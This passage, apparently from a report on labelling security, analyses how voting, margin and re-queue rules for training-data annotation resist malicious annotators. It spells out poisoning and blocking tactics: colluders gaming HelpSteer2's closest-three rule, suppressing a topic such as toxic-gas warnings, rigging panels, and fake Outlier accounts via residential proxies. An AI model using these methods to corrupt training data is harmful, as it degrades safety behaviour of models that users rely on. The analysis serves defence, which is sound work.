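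WorkFusion, which sells automation software, offers a similar rule called "2 + 1". According to its *Adjudication Rules*, the software posts two copies of a task and adds a third if the answers differ. If the third answer matches neither, the software stops and delivers all three with a note that it found no confidence. The developer then has to keep such items out of training.

With two labels, that last outcome is impossible because the third vote always matches one of the others. The rule is then a majority of three that skips the third vote when it couldn't change the result. If attackers control 10% of the pool and honest annotators never make mistakes, the first two votes differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The re-queue step saves money here because the developer pays for an average of 2.18 votes per attacked item instead of three, but it adds no protection, since the leak rate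 is still 2.8%.

Label Studio has a more flexible version, in which developers choose a measure of agreement, a threshold, and the maximum number of extra annotators, according to HumanSignal's *How to Configure Task Assignment Settings for Optimal Workflow*. HumanSignal's *Task agreement and how it is calculated* says that nobody can mark an item complete until its agreement reaches the threshold. Whether this protects against attackers depends on the threshold. When a panel of three chooses between two labels, at least two votes always match, so a rule that accepts two matching votes would never call in extra annotators.

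### Voting until one label leads

Margin voting has no fixed panel size. The developer collects votes one at a time and stops when one label leads by a set number of votes, the margin δ. With δ = 2, the vote can end 2–0, 3–1, 4–2 and so on.

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis analyse this as a random walk that starts at zero and moves up one step for each right vote and down one step for each wrong one. Voting ends when the walk reaches +δ or −δ. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one of them has lost everything.

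Let *p* be the probability that a vote on the item is right and φ = p / (1 − p) the odds of that. The probability of ending with the right label is

φ^δ / (1 + φ^δ)

Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, turns any sequence of votes that ends with the right label ahead by δ into one that ends with the wrong label ahead by δ. In both sequences all the other votes cancel out in pairs, so the original is more likely by a factor of φ for each vote of the lead, or φ^δ in total. This holds for every sequence that ends with the right label ahead by δ, so the odds of the right result are φ^δ to 1.

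The average number of votes is

δ · (φ + 1) / (φ − 1) · (φ^δ − 1) / (φ^δ + 1)

unless *p* is exactly 1/2, in which case it is δ².

If attackers control 10% of the pool and honest annotators never make mistakes, φ is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A margin of two leaks 1 / (1 + 9²) = 1.2% of attacked items and takes 2.44 votes on average. A margin of three leaks 0.14% and takes 3.74 votes. The next table compares margins with fixed panels at the same 10% share. To keep the comparison fair, it assumes the developer stops polling a fixed panel as soon as one label has a majority.

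| Rule | Wrong labels (*e* = 0%) | Average votes | Wrong labels (*e* = 20%) | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.18 | 19.1% | 2.40 |
| Majority of five | 0.86% | 3.32 | 13.8% | 3.85 |
| Majority of seven | 0.27% | 4.44 | 10.2% | 5.30 |
| Margin of two | 1.2% | 2.44 | 13.1% | 3.35 |
| Margin of three | 0.14% | 3.74 | 5.6% | 6.06 |
| Margin of four | 0.02% | 5.00 | 2.2% | 8.68 |

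When honest annotators make no mistakes, requiring a margin of three votes gives fewer wrong labels than a majority of seven and uses fewer votes. When they err 20% of the time, it uses slightly more votes but almost halves the share of wrong labels. The advantage comes from using votes where they are needed, since an easy item ends at 3–0 while a fixed panel of seven needs at least four votes on every item.

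Margins also reduce the errors the attacker causes, which larger panels hardly do when honest annotators err 20% of the time. With a margin of three, 1.5% of items would get the wrong label without attackers, and the attack adds 4 percentage points, compared with 8 for a panel of five. Keeping wrong labels below 1% of attacked items requires a panel of 25 or a margin of five. The margin needs 11 votes on average, while the panel needs about 18 if the developer stops collecting votes once one label has a majority.

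The developer has to pay for the wider margin on every item, though, because nobody knows which ones are under attack. By Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis's formula, making up for less accurate voters requires multiplying the margin by the logarithm of the old odds of a correct vote, divided by the logarithm of the new odds. If honest annotators err 20% of the time, an attacker with 10% of the pool lowers the odds from 4 to about 2.57. A margin of three would then have to become 4.4 to restore the original accuracy, which in practice means five. This raises the average on items that nobody attacks from 4.8 votes to 8.3.

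The margin doesn't have to be the same in both directions. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis mention in a footnote that a bank might want a lead of three before flagging an account for money laundering but a lead of one to dismiss the alert. A forum could likewise require a lead of three for "harmless" and a lead of one for "abusive". If attackers with 10% of the pool try to pass abuse off as harmless, and honest annotators never make mistakes, they succeed on 0.12% of abusive messages, and the developer needs an average of only 1.24 votes per abusive message. But if they try to get harmless messages marked as abusive, they succeed on 11%, which is worse than the 10% with a single annotator. Unequal margins therefore only make sense for a developer who is confident about which way an attacker would push.

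Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used margin voting among language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake by holding a vote on every move. They chose the rule because it is related to the sequential probability ratio test, an optimal statistical method for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) adapts the same test to human workers of different ability and limits the number of votes.

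Meyerson and colleagues note that nobody has a simple formula for the accuracy of margin voting when there are three or more possible answers. They instead assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same answer. This assumption is pessimistic for random model errors, but coordinated attackers would aim to concentrate their votes in this way.

### Disputed items are the hard ones

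Margin voting helps only if most votes on the item are right. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis tested their formulas on Bluebirds, a set of 108 bird images with 39 votes each. They drew votes at random from the 39 until one label had the required lead, and repeated this 100 times per image. The formulas predicted the results well, even where the vote did badly. On about a third of the images, most workers were wrong. For one image with a *p* of 0.36, the vote gave the right label in 26% of runs with a margin of two and 1% with a margin of six. The larger margin also raised the average number of votes from 3.8 to 16.7, so the developer would have paid more than four times as much for a label that was less likely to be right.

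Items that go back to the pool are more likely than average to be of this kind. Suppose again that half the items are easy, with honest annotators erring 5% of the time, and half are hard, with honest annotators erring 35% of the time. Without attackers, a panel of five with a quota of four sends back 2.3% of the easy items and 52% of the hard ones, so 96% of the re-queued items are hard. New votes on the re-queued items will be wrong 34% of the time on average, compared with 20% across the whole mixture.

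A forecast based on average accuracy can therefore be far too optimistic. With attackers at 10% of the pool and a uniform honest error rate of 20%, a margin of three gives the wrong label on 5.6% of attacked items. With the mixture, the rate is 0.5% for easy items, 26% for hard ones and 13.4% overall. An attacker who cast false votes only on hard items would succeed on 26% of them.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 close calls. These were items from MNLI and a similar collection, SNLI, in which the winning label had only three of the original five votes. The winning label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One SNLI item described a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and three of the five original annotators said she was definitely listening to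 music. In the new vote, 93 out of 100 said this was neither definitely right nor definitely wrong.

The number of votes doesn't explain all of that change. Nie and colleagues screened their annotators with test questions, so some of the new labels may be better because the voters were better. But the items were also unusually contentious. By the researchers' measure, votes on them were more than twice as spread out as votes on a sample of items where the first five annotators had been unanimous. On one item, about whether a person with a parachute was falling to safety, 100 votes split 50–50. More votes can't settle a question like that, and a margin rule would keep adding votes until it hit the cap or chance produced a lead.

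When items vary in difficulty, a label that wins 4–2 tends to be less reliable than one that wins 2–0, because a long vote suggests that the item is hard. If every item were equally hard, the two results would be equally reliable because the lead is the same. In the Bluebirds simulation with a margin of two, the label was right in 84% of votes that ended 2–0 and 80% of those that ended 4–2. The difference is small, but a cautious developer could require a bigger lead as a vote gets longer.

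Some stopping rules adjust to difficulty. The rule in *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) assumes that the developer knows each worker's past performance, and it estimates an item's difficulty as the answers arrive. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) tests a rule that uses few workers when one answer is far ahead and more when the vote is close. In a simulation based on real workloads, this rule kept errors under 5% with fewer than eight workers per item on average. Neither rule could distinguish a hard item from an attacked one by the votes alone. As long as most votes on the item are right, the response to both is to ask more people.

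### Keeping or discarding the earlier votes

When a disputed item returns to the pool, the developer can keep its existing votes or discard them and start again. This choice affects security as much as the quota does. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a panel of five with a quota of four splits 3–2. If the developer keeps those votes, leaves the quota at four and asks one more annotator at a time, one label must reach four votes by the seventh vote. The result is the same as a simple majority vote of seven, so the strict quota has lost most of its value. In general, with two labels, keeping old votes under a fixed quota of *q* gives the same result as a simple majority vote of 2*q* − 1, however many times the item goes back.

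The table shows the results for a first panel of five with a quota of four, attackers at 10% of the pool, and no cap on further votes.

| Treatment of disputed items | Wrong labels (*e* = 0%) | Average votes | Wrong labels (*e* = 20%) | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them out of training | 0.05% | 5.0 | 2.4% | 5.0 |
| Discard the votes, draw new panels of five | 0.05% | 5.4 | 4.0% | 8.4 |
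| Keep the votes, continue to a lead of three | 0.06% | 5.2 | 4.6% | 7.1 |
| Keep the votes, continue to four votes | 0.27% | 5.1 | 10.2% | 5.6 |

Keeping disputed items out of training lets through the fewest wrong labels. No form of re-queuing can lower that number, because sending an item back doesn't undo any label the developer has already accepted, and it gives the attacker another chance on the disputed items. Extra votes recover good items but also let in a few more bad ones. This trade-off is usually worthwhile when a quarter or more of all items would otherwise be lost.

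Discarding votes is wasteful if the developer has no reason to distrust them. If a developer requires a unanimous panel of three and draws a new panel after every split, the odds of ending with the right label are φ³, the same as with a margin of three. At φ = 9, both rules accept a wrong label 0.14% of the time, but fresh panels use 4.11 votes on average and the margin rule uses 3.74. If honest annotators err 20% of the time, the averages rise to 7.6 and 6.1 votes.

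It makes more sense to discard particular votes that look suspect. On Mechanical Turk, the developer could exclude rejected answers from the count. In Label Studio, a reviewer can reject a vote and pass the item on, which opens one place for a different annotator. WorkFusion lets the developer withdraw all of a worker's answers from a batch and recalculates the majority. It can also withdraw them automatically, for instance when a worker answers in seven seconds or less, and order replacement answers that don't count towards the maximum.

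A re-queued item can also reach someone who has already voted on it. If the software counts both votes, a lone saboteur can outvote honest annotators who never make mistakes. Under the "2 + 1" rule, for example, the saboteur could create a 1–1 split and then break it. This would be rare if annotators were drawn at random from a large pool. Under a margin of two, one crowdworker who casts 4% of all votes, like the busiest people in Anthropic's data, would flip about 0.17% of attacked items if repeat votes counted, and none otherwise. The risk is higher if the software offers a returned item to whoever is online or lets annotators look for it.

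Barring repeat votes also helps against groups of malicious annotators. If four of 40 annotators are malicious and the honest ones never make mistakes, a margin of two lets through 1.2% of attacked items when repeats are allowed and 0.85% when they are barred, because each malicious vote uses up one of the four. But a small pool can run out of annotators if nobody can vote twice. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis allowed repeat votes in their simulation for this reason, and found that it made little difference for margins up to about five.

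### Saving votes by predicting dissent

More votes cost more money, so developers look for votes they can skip. The safest to skip are those that can't change the result, and Li and Li show how to tell when only such votes remain. In their tests with language models and a budget of 16 answers per question, stopping at that point saved 28–30% of the answers and changed none of the results. The guarantee holds even if voters abstain or influence one another, so attackers can't exploit early stopping to change a result.

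Liao and colleagues go further and cancel votes that could have mattered. They train a model to predict which planned votes will be "minority reports", their term for votes that disagree with the final majority. The model uses how ambiguous the image seems and how often the annotator has disagreed with the majority before. The system cancels a vote only if the question already has at least three votes and less than 20% of them dissent, so a question with three to five votes must have no dissent.

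A simulation tested the idea on about a million recorded votes by 94 annotators, who had answered questions such as whether an object in a street image was a human being. The system cancelled over 35% of the votes and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged.

Cancelling votes after a unanimous start does little harm when attackers land on panels at random. A cruder rule for a panel of seven would cancel all remaining votes whenever the first three agree. If attackers control 10% of the pool and honest annotators never make mistakes, this rule raises the leak rate from 0.27% to 0.33%. It also lowers the average number of votes to 3.63, compared with 4.44 for a developer who stops only once a majority is certain.

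The 99.9% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because Liao and colleagues measure quality by agreement with the full majority vote, not with the truth. They argue that a platform would use the majority label anyway, which is reasonable when the aim is to save money. But if attackers win a majority, a system that reproduces their label is scored as correct. The simulation also covered roughly 196,000 questions, so the remaining 0.1% is almost 200 labels, which may be more than an attacker needs.

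Predicting dissent doesn't reliably remove saboteurs either. Someone who votes honestly on most items and lies on a few will have a good record, and the system will keep their votes. It may cancel honest people's votes instead. In the simulation, nine of the 87 annotators lost more than half their work at the highest cancellation rate. A coordinated group that repeatedly outvoted one honest annotator could make that person look like a habitual dissenter, and the system would then cancel their votes on other items too.

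## What happens to items that stay disputed

Any re-queue rule with a cap leaves some items without a label. The developer can drop such an item, accept whichever label is ahead, ask an expert, or keep all the votes and train the model on how they split. This choice determines what an attacker gains by causing a dispute.

### Four ways to end a dispute

With a panel of five, a quota of four and a cap of five, every 3–2 split must be handled in one of these ways. The table covers three of them, for attacked items when attackers control 10% of the pool. It assumes the expert errs on 5% of the items they see.

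| Ending | Wrong labels (*e* = 0%) | Items lost (*e* = 0%) | Wrong labels (*e* = 20%) | Items lost (*e* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | 0.05% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 41% |
| Accept the leading label | 0.86% | none | 13.8% | none |
| Ask the expert | 0.45% | none | 4.4% | none |

If the developer drops disputed items, an attacker only has to split the panel to remove an item. The developer can instead keep them under a catch-all label. In *SQUARE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) built a Korean collection of sensitive questions and had three annotators sort each one by type. No type won a majority on 13.0% of the sensitive questions, and the researchers filed these under "etc." and published the raw agreement data. Under this rule, an attacker who forces a dispute can change a question's category but can't remove it from the collection.

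Accepting the leading label gives the same result as a simple majority of five, so the strict quota no longer protects anything.

Sending disputed items to an expert keeps them in the dataset and still catches most wrong labels, but the expert has to review every one, and attackers can create more whenever they like. The expert's assumed 5% error rate may be too low, since disputed items are mostly hard ones. If the expert is corrupt, one person again decides the label of every item on which the panel failed to agree.

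Some developers might have an AI system settle disputed items. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI annotators label each item and explain their choices, then had a fourth AI system compare the explanations and choose the final label. This beat the strongest rival method by 4.5 percentage points. However, the researchers counted a label as correct if at least two of five human annotators had chosen it. When an item has two possible labels and the humans split 3–2, both labels count as correct, so the result is little evidence of whether the AI system settles close disputes correctly.

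Training on the spread means that a 3–2 vote enters the data as 60% A and 40% B instead of as a plain A. This keeps information that a majority vote discards, including the attacker's votes. If the developer does it for every item and honest annotators never make mistakes, the wrong label's average weight on attacked items equals the attackers' pool share. That is 10%, and larger panels no longer reduce it. If the developer uses the spread only for disputed items, the wrong label's average weight with a panel of five is 3.4%, compared with 0.86% under a simple majority.

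A 60–40 record still favours the right answer, so these percentages aren't equivalent to the same number of false labels. A reward model trained on such a record should still prefer the right answer, but by a smaller margin. The attacker therefore weakens the preference on many items instead of reversing it on a few, which may be enough if the goal is only to make warnings about toxic gas score lower.

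A developer also can't safely replace the votes with an AI model's estimate of their spread. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which developers train on problems with a single checkable answer, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On items where human annotators disagreed strongly, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. The models dated from around the start of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

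### HelpSteer2 and the three closest ratings

HelpSteer2, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2024, is a well-documented case of a real re-queue rule for preference data. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on several qualities, including helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe what happened when they disagreed:

1. Three annotators rated each answer.
2. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it.
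3. The researchers kept the three ratings that were closest together.
4. If the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer in a pair still differed by more than 2, they removed the pair.

On average, 3.41 annotators rated each sample. Since an extension added two annotators, about a fifth of the samples must have needed one. The last step removed about 10% of the samples. Together, all the checks by NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, kept about half of all the annotations out of the final data set.

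Agreement rose a great deal, as measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer guidelines, quality checks and the selection of the closest ratings, then to 0.791 after the final removals. Part of this rise is automatic, because keeping the closest three of five ratings would increase agreement even if the ratings were random. Higher agreement therefore doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate.

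The reward models provide better evidence. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model rates the better of two answers higher, a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. But HelpSteer2 also had different questions and answers from stronger models, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the extra annotators.

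NVIDIA designed these rules for quality, not security, and two colluding annotators can exploit the closest-three rule when the honest annotators disagree. Suppose both colluders rate a good answer 1 to lower its score. If the three honest annotators all rate it 4, the rule keeps the 4s and discards the 1s. But if the honest ratings are 2, 3 and 4, the closest three ratings are 1, 1 and 2. The rule then discards the 3 and the 4 as outliers, and the answer averages 1.33 instead of the honest average of 3. In a simple majority vote between two labels, two malicious annotators out of five could never change the result if the three honest ones all voted correctly.

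Colluders do better here by lying moderately. If both had rated the answer 0, their group of three (0, 0 and 2) would have spanned 2 points, the same as the honest group, and they might have lost. A moderate lie can also prevent the extension. When the first three ratings are 1, 1 and 3, the gap is only 2 points, so nobody else votes.

However, the two extra ratings make an answer unlikely to fail the final test. Any five ratings from 0 to 4 include at least three within 2 points of one another, so an answer with all five ratings intact always passes. Presumably, either the removed samples had fewer usable ratings by then, or the same three annotators had to agree on both answers in a pair.

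### What the successors do

Items in the later NVIDIA data sets are easier to block. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared the two answers directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers again kept the three closest votes and dropped the 10% of tasks on which those votes still spanned more than 2 points. One example has votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the item is dropped.

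They also excluded the 22% of samples whose average vote rounded to zero, as with votes of −1, −1 and 1. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 with the first filter and to 0.878 with the second. But in that example, one vote was enough to exclude an item that a simple majority would have settled in favour of the first answer, since two annotators slightly preferred it and one slightly preferred the second.

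Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the same rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for a set of more than 40,000 comparisons with three to five annotators each. Annotators could also mark "Neither response is valid", and a single such vote removed the sample. If attackers control 10% of the pool and always cast this vote on the items they target, they remove 27.1% of targeted items with three annotators and 41% of those with five. Adding annotators makes this attack more effective because each additional annotator could be an attacker.

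### Why a stricter quota helps blockers

The same trade-off applies to any panel of *n* that chooses between two labels with a quota of *k*. If honest annotators never make mistakes, attackers need *k* votes to flip an item and *n* − *k* + 1 to block it, which leaves the honest members with only *k* − 1. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so when the developer raises the quota by one, attackers need one more vote to flip an item and one fewer to block it.

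The next table shows how often attackers with 10% of the pool get enough votes for each goal.

| Panel and quota | Votes to flip | Chance | Votes to block | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27.1% |
| Three of five | 3 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |
| Five of seven | 5 | 0.02% | 3 | 2.6% |

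Under a simple majority, attackers can keep the right label out only by getting the wrong one in. Under unanimity, a single malicious annotator can block a panel of three, and 27.1% of panels have at least one. Requiring unanimity as a precaution against poisoning therefore cuts flips from 2.8% to 0.1% but lets the same attackers keep more than a quarter of their targets out of training.

A larger panel can protect better against both flipping and blocking. Requiring five of seven votes does better on both than requiring four of five, but it takes two more votes per item.

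Re-queuing also makes it harder to keep an item blocked, because an attacker has to block each new panel and may not be drawn for it. When panels of three must be unanimous, the share of attacked items that stay blocked falls from 27.1% after one panel to 7.3% after two and 2.0% after three. This is a better argument for the re-queue rule than fewer wrong labels, since re-queuing can't reduce those.

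The benefit is smaller when honest annotators make mistakes, because their mistakes also keep items disputed, as a blocker's votes do. If they err 20% of the time, 11% of items are still disputed after three panels even without an attack. If attackers who make up 10% of the pool vote for the wrong label, the figure rises to 22%.

### Removing a topic from the training data

A blocker can target a single topic. Suppose a data set has 100,000 items, of which 500 concern dangerous mixtures of household chemicals, and the developer drops every item on which a panel of three isn't unanimous. Attackers who make up 10% of the pool dissent on those 500 items and vote honestly on the rest. They remove about 136 items, or 0.14% of the data set, too few to notice in the total. The model is then trained on fewer comparisons in which the answer warning about toxic gas wins. A search for false labels wouldn't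 reveal the attack, because every label left in the data is correct.

Removing a quarter of a topic still leaves most of it in place. The attackers would need about 54% of the pool to block 90% of the 500 items, provided the developer assigns annotators at random. If annotators can choose their items, a single account that labels all 500 can block every one.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated a closely related attack in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. On the social network X, volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, other volunteers rate these notes, and an algorithm publishes the ones that seem helpful to people with different leanings. The researchers ran the real algorithm on simulated data, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down helpful notes with one political leaning and rated everything else honestly.

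When these raters made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note they targeted, while notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. In some simulations with polarised raters or raters who favoured notes from one side, a 5% share was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

Community Notes weighs ratings in a more complicated way than a panel does, so these thresholds don't apply to labelling. Truong and colleagues also didn't train a model on the surviving notes. Their simulation shows that a minority can use a consensus rule to selectively suppress material, but not how much losing that material would harm a model.

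They do suggest watching for it by tracking sudden falls in the number of published notes within one group. A developer could similarly record the share of disputed items by topic. In the chemical example, honest annotators who never make mistakes would produce no disputes, so a rate of 27% on one topic would stand out. The developer would need to sort the items by topic without using the votes, since attackers can distort them.

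### What exclusion costs without an attacker

Excluding disputed items removes little data when a simple majority decides and there are few possible labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected five labels for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs in SNLI. On 2% of the pairs, none of the three labels got three votes, and the researchers left these pairs out of training and testing. *OCNLI* (2020), on a similar Chinese dataset, reports that the share of pairs without a majority was 1.8% for MNLI and between 1.2% and 1.7% for its own data.

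Some of this 2% were presumably ambiguous pairs rather than careless mistakes. Individual annotators matched the final label 89% of the time. If they had all erred independently 11% of the time, and equally often towards each wrong label, only about 0.8% of pairs would have lacked a majority. More votes might not have settled the ambiguous pairs. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites earlier work by Pavlick and colleagues, who found that the proportion of disagreement usually stays the same however many annotations an item receives.

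A stricter quota excludes far more items. Only 58% of the SNLI pairs had a unanimous label, so requiring unanimity would have excluded 42% of them instead of 2%. In CommitmentBank, a collection of 1,200 short texts with at least eight annotations each, earlier researchers discarded any text on which fewer than 80% of the annotations fell into the same category. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) calls that rule a bit too stringent and adopts a slightly looser one, under which 410 of the 840 training texts still count as disagreements.

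In preference data, disagreement is common and mostly isn't error. *Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause, often finding several causes for one pair:

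| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A question with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

If one person prefers a short answer and another a long one, neither has mislabelled anything, and an expert would only add a third opinion. But the last two rows matter for security. In MultiPref, annotators often disagreed about refusals and safety, so a developer who drops disputed pairs removes some of the data on those topics even without an attack. A blocker targeting those topics would then have less left to remove, and the disputes they added would be harder to notice.

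Keeping these pairs under a majority label also has a drawback, because ordinary reward models don't learn that people disagreed. The researchers tested whether a small gap between the scores of two answers indicated a divisive pair, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standard reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual vote didn't help, since the models still gave each answer a single score.

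The researchers then trained a model to predict both an average score and how much people's scores would vary. It picked the preferred answer about as often as the standard model did, and its results on divisive pairs rose to 0.615 and 0.582, though it was still a weak detector. A developer could use such a model to treat divisive pairs differently in later training, but its predictions don't show whether taste or sabotage made a pair divisive.

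### Training with and without disputed items

Several experiments have compared models trained on all items with models trained only on those annotators agreed on. The largest uses Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers classified about 668,000 galaxies, averaging 38 votes per image. *Deep learning from the crowd* (Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez, 2026) measures agreement by squaring each label's share of the votes and adding the results. With two labels and five votes, a 4–1 split would score 0.68 and a 3–2 split 0.52, so a threshold of 0.6 would require at least four matching votes.

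Models trained on images with an agreement of at least 0.6 matched the majority label more than 99% of the time on test images that met the same threshold. On the full test set, which included the difficult images, the best single model matched the majority on 90.9% of images. That model was trained on nearly all the images, down to an agreement of 0.3. Filtering the training images therefore looks best when the test images are filtered too. Both tests treated the majority vote as correct, although it may be wrong on the most disputed galaxies.

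Smaller studies suggest that it is safe to drop the items with the closest votes, but not every item short of full agreement. *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021) describes tests on tissue images labelled by seven annotators. Leaving out only the images with a 4–3 split gave slightly better results than training on all the images. Training on only the very easy images, where all seven annotators agreed, gave worse results.

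*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found something similar for offensive messages. Adding mildly disputed messages to the clear ones in the training data helped most on ambiguous test messages, raising the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.552 to 0.574. Even on those test messages, training on clear and mildly disputed examples worked better than training on ambiguous ones.

There is less evidence for preference data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which concerns chatbots designed to be engaging, compared reward models trained on pairs where all three annotators agreed with models trained on less filtered data. Training on unanimous pairs raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points on unanimous test pairs, but hardly changed it on pairs judged by one person. The researchers found that data with lower agreement also worked well, though they warn that tasks requiring factual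 precision may need a stricter standard.

These experiments don't measure how much a model loses when an attacker blocks items. The items excluded in them were ones honest people found hard, and a model may not lose much without those. But an attacker can force a dispute on an easy item, such as the bleach question, where the excluded label was both correct and useful. A developer who concludes from these studies that disputed items are dispensable would underestimate the loss from such an attack.

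### Noise or a real difference of opinion

Filtering out disputed items is easiest to justify when an item has a right answer. If the panel can't agree on whether a mixture gives off toxic gas, at least one annotator is wrong, and a missing label is safer than a false one. Filtering also removes close votes that an attacker may have won because one honest annotator made a mistake.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, set out the case for keeping disagreement. Developers often treat a dissenting annotator as careless or biased, when that person may know more than the majority. For example, a member of the community that a message insults may recognise the insult when others miss it. Majority voting always discards the dissenting vote, and dropping the item removes the question from the data as well. The researchers cite evidence that majority labels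 agree disproportionately with white annotators.

Keeping every vote makes sabotage easier, though, because a false vote looks the same as a sincere minority opinion. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge the tension between preserving opinions and removing noise, and say the approach will see limited use without other ways to check quality. They mention control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about the answer. These would expose a spammer, but not a saboteur who answers them honestly.

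Models that predict each annotator's votes separately don't remove the difficulty either. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models make larger errors for annotators who disagree more with others, even though they are supposed to represent those annotators better.

The developer can also treat a dispute as a sign that the question was badly put. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that excluding doubtful annotations may discard valid information, and proposes revising the item or the instructions and then collecting new votes. If annotators are split over length, for instance, the developer could tell them what length the user wants or ask about accuracy separately. Clearer rules don't end all disputes. Ke and colleagues had annotators try out the guidelines and then rewrote whatever had confused them, but agreement in the final round of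 a two-label task about medical privacy was only 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa. Revising a question still removes disagreements that have nothing to do with the answer, so there are fewer honest splits that could mask an attacker's votes.

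## When the votes are not independent

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if annotators make them on different items. If two honest annotators each err on 20% of items, independently of each other, both are wrong on 4% of items. If they always err on the same items, both are wrong on 20%, so the second vote adds no information.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two voters with error rates p₁ and p₂ are wrong together:

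P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is how often both voters would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who always fail together. If each voter has an error rate of 20% and the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of items, more than double the 4% expected from independent voters. The researchers apply the formula to AI models that check factual claims, but it is ordinary statistics and works equally well for people.

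Annotators' errors can coincide because someone coordinates them, because they rely on the same tool, or because the same thing misleads them all.

### Colluders who meet on the same panel

Collusion does less damage than one might expect if the developer draws panels at random from a large pool. The capture formula already assumes that all malicious annotators on a panel vote for the same wrong label, so agreeing on that label in advance gives them no further advantage. They gain if they can get onto the same panel more often than they would by chance.

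Suppose attackers cast 10% of all votes, all within a quarter of the working hours, and the software fills panels of three with whoever is online. During those hours they cast 40% of the votes and hold a majority on 35% of the panels. Averaged over all hours, the leak rate is 8.8%, compared with 2.8% if they had spread the same votes evenly.

Attackers also gain if the developer miscounts them. In a pool of 960 honest people with one account each and one saboteur with 40 accounts, the saboteur is about 0.1% of the people but holds 4% of the accounts, enough to capture about 0.5% of panels of three. If each of those 40 accounts does three times as much work as an honest one, the saboteur casts 11% of the votes and captures about 3.4% of panels. The developer therefore has to measure the attacker's share of the pool in votes, because even a count of accounts can badly underestimate it.

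Even without an attack, the busiest annotators can be inaccurate. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* examines four public data sets. In two of them, workers who answered more questions tended to be less accurate (correlations of about −0.38), and some of the busiest did no better than guessing. The other two showed almost no relationship. Limiting how many items each account may label would reduce these workers' influence, but an attacker with enough accounts could stay under the limit.

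### The trade in annotator accounts

An attacker could plausibly get 40 accounts. Reporters for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on labelling platforms, mainly Outlier, which Scale AI owns. The trade exists because Outlier pays people in Europe and North America far more than people in Kenya or India for similar work. Workers in poorer countries buy or rent a Western account, or split the earnings with its owner.

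One reporter posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the reporter's address and phone number to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The man signed up through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home, because Outlier checks for ordinary VPNs. When the system asked for photo ID, the reporter stopped. The man said he got ten false accounts a day this way.

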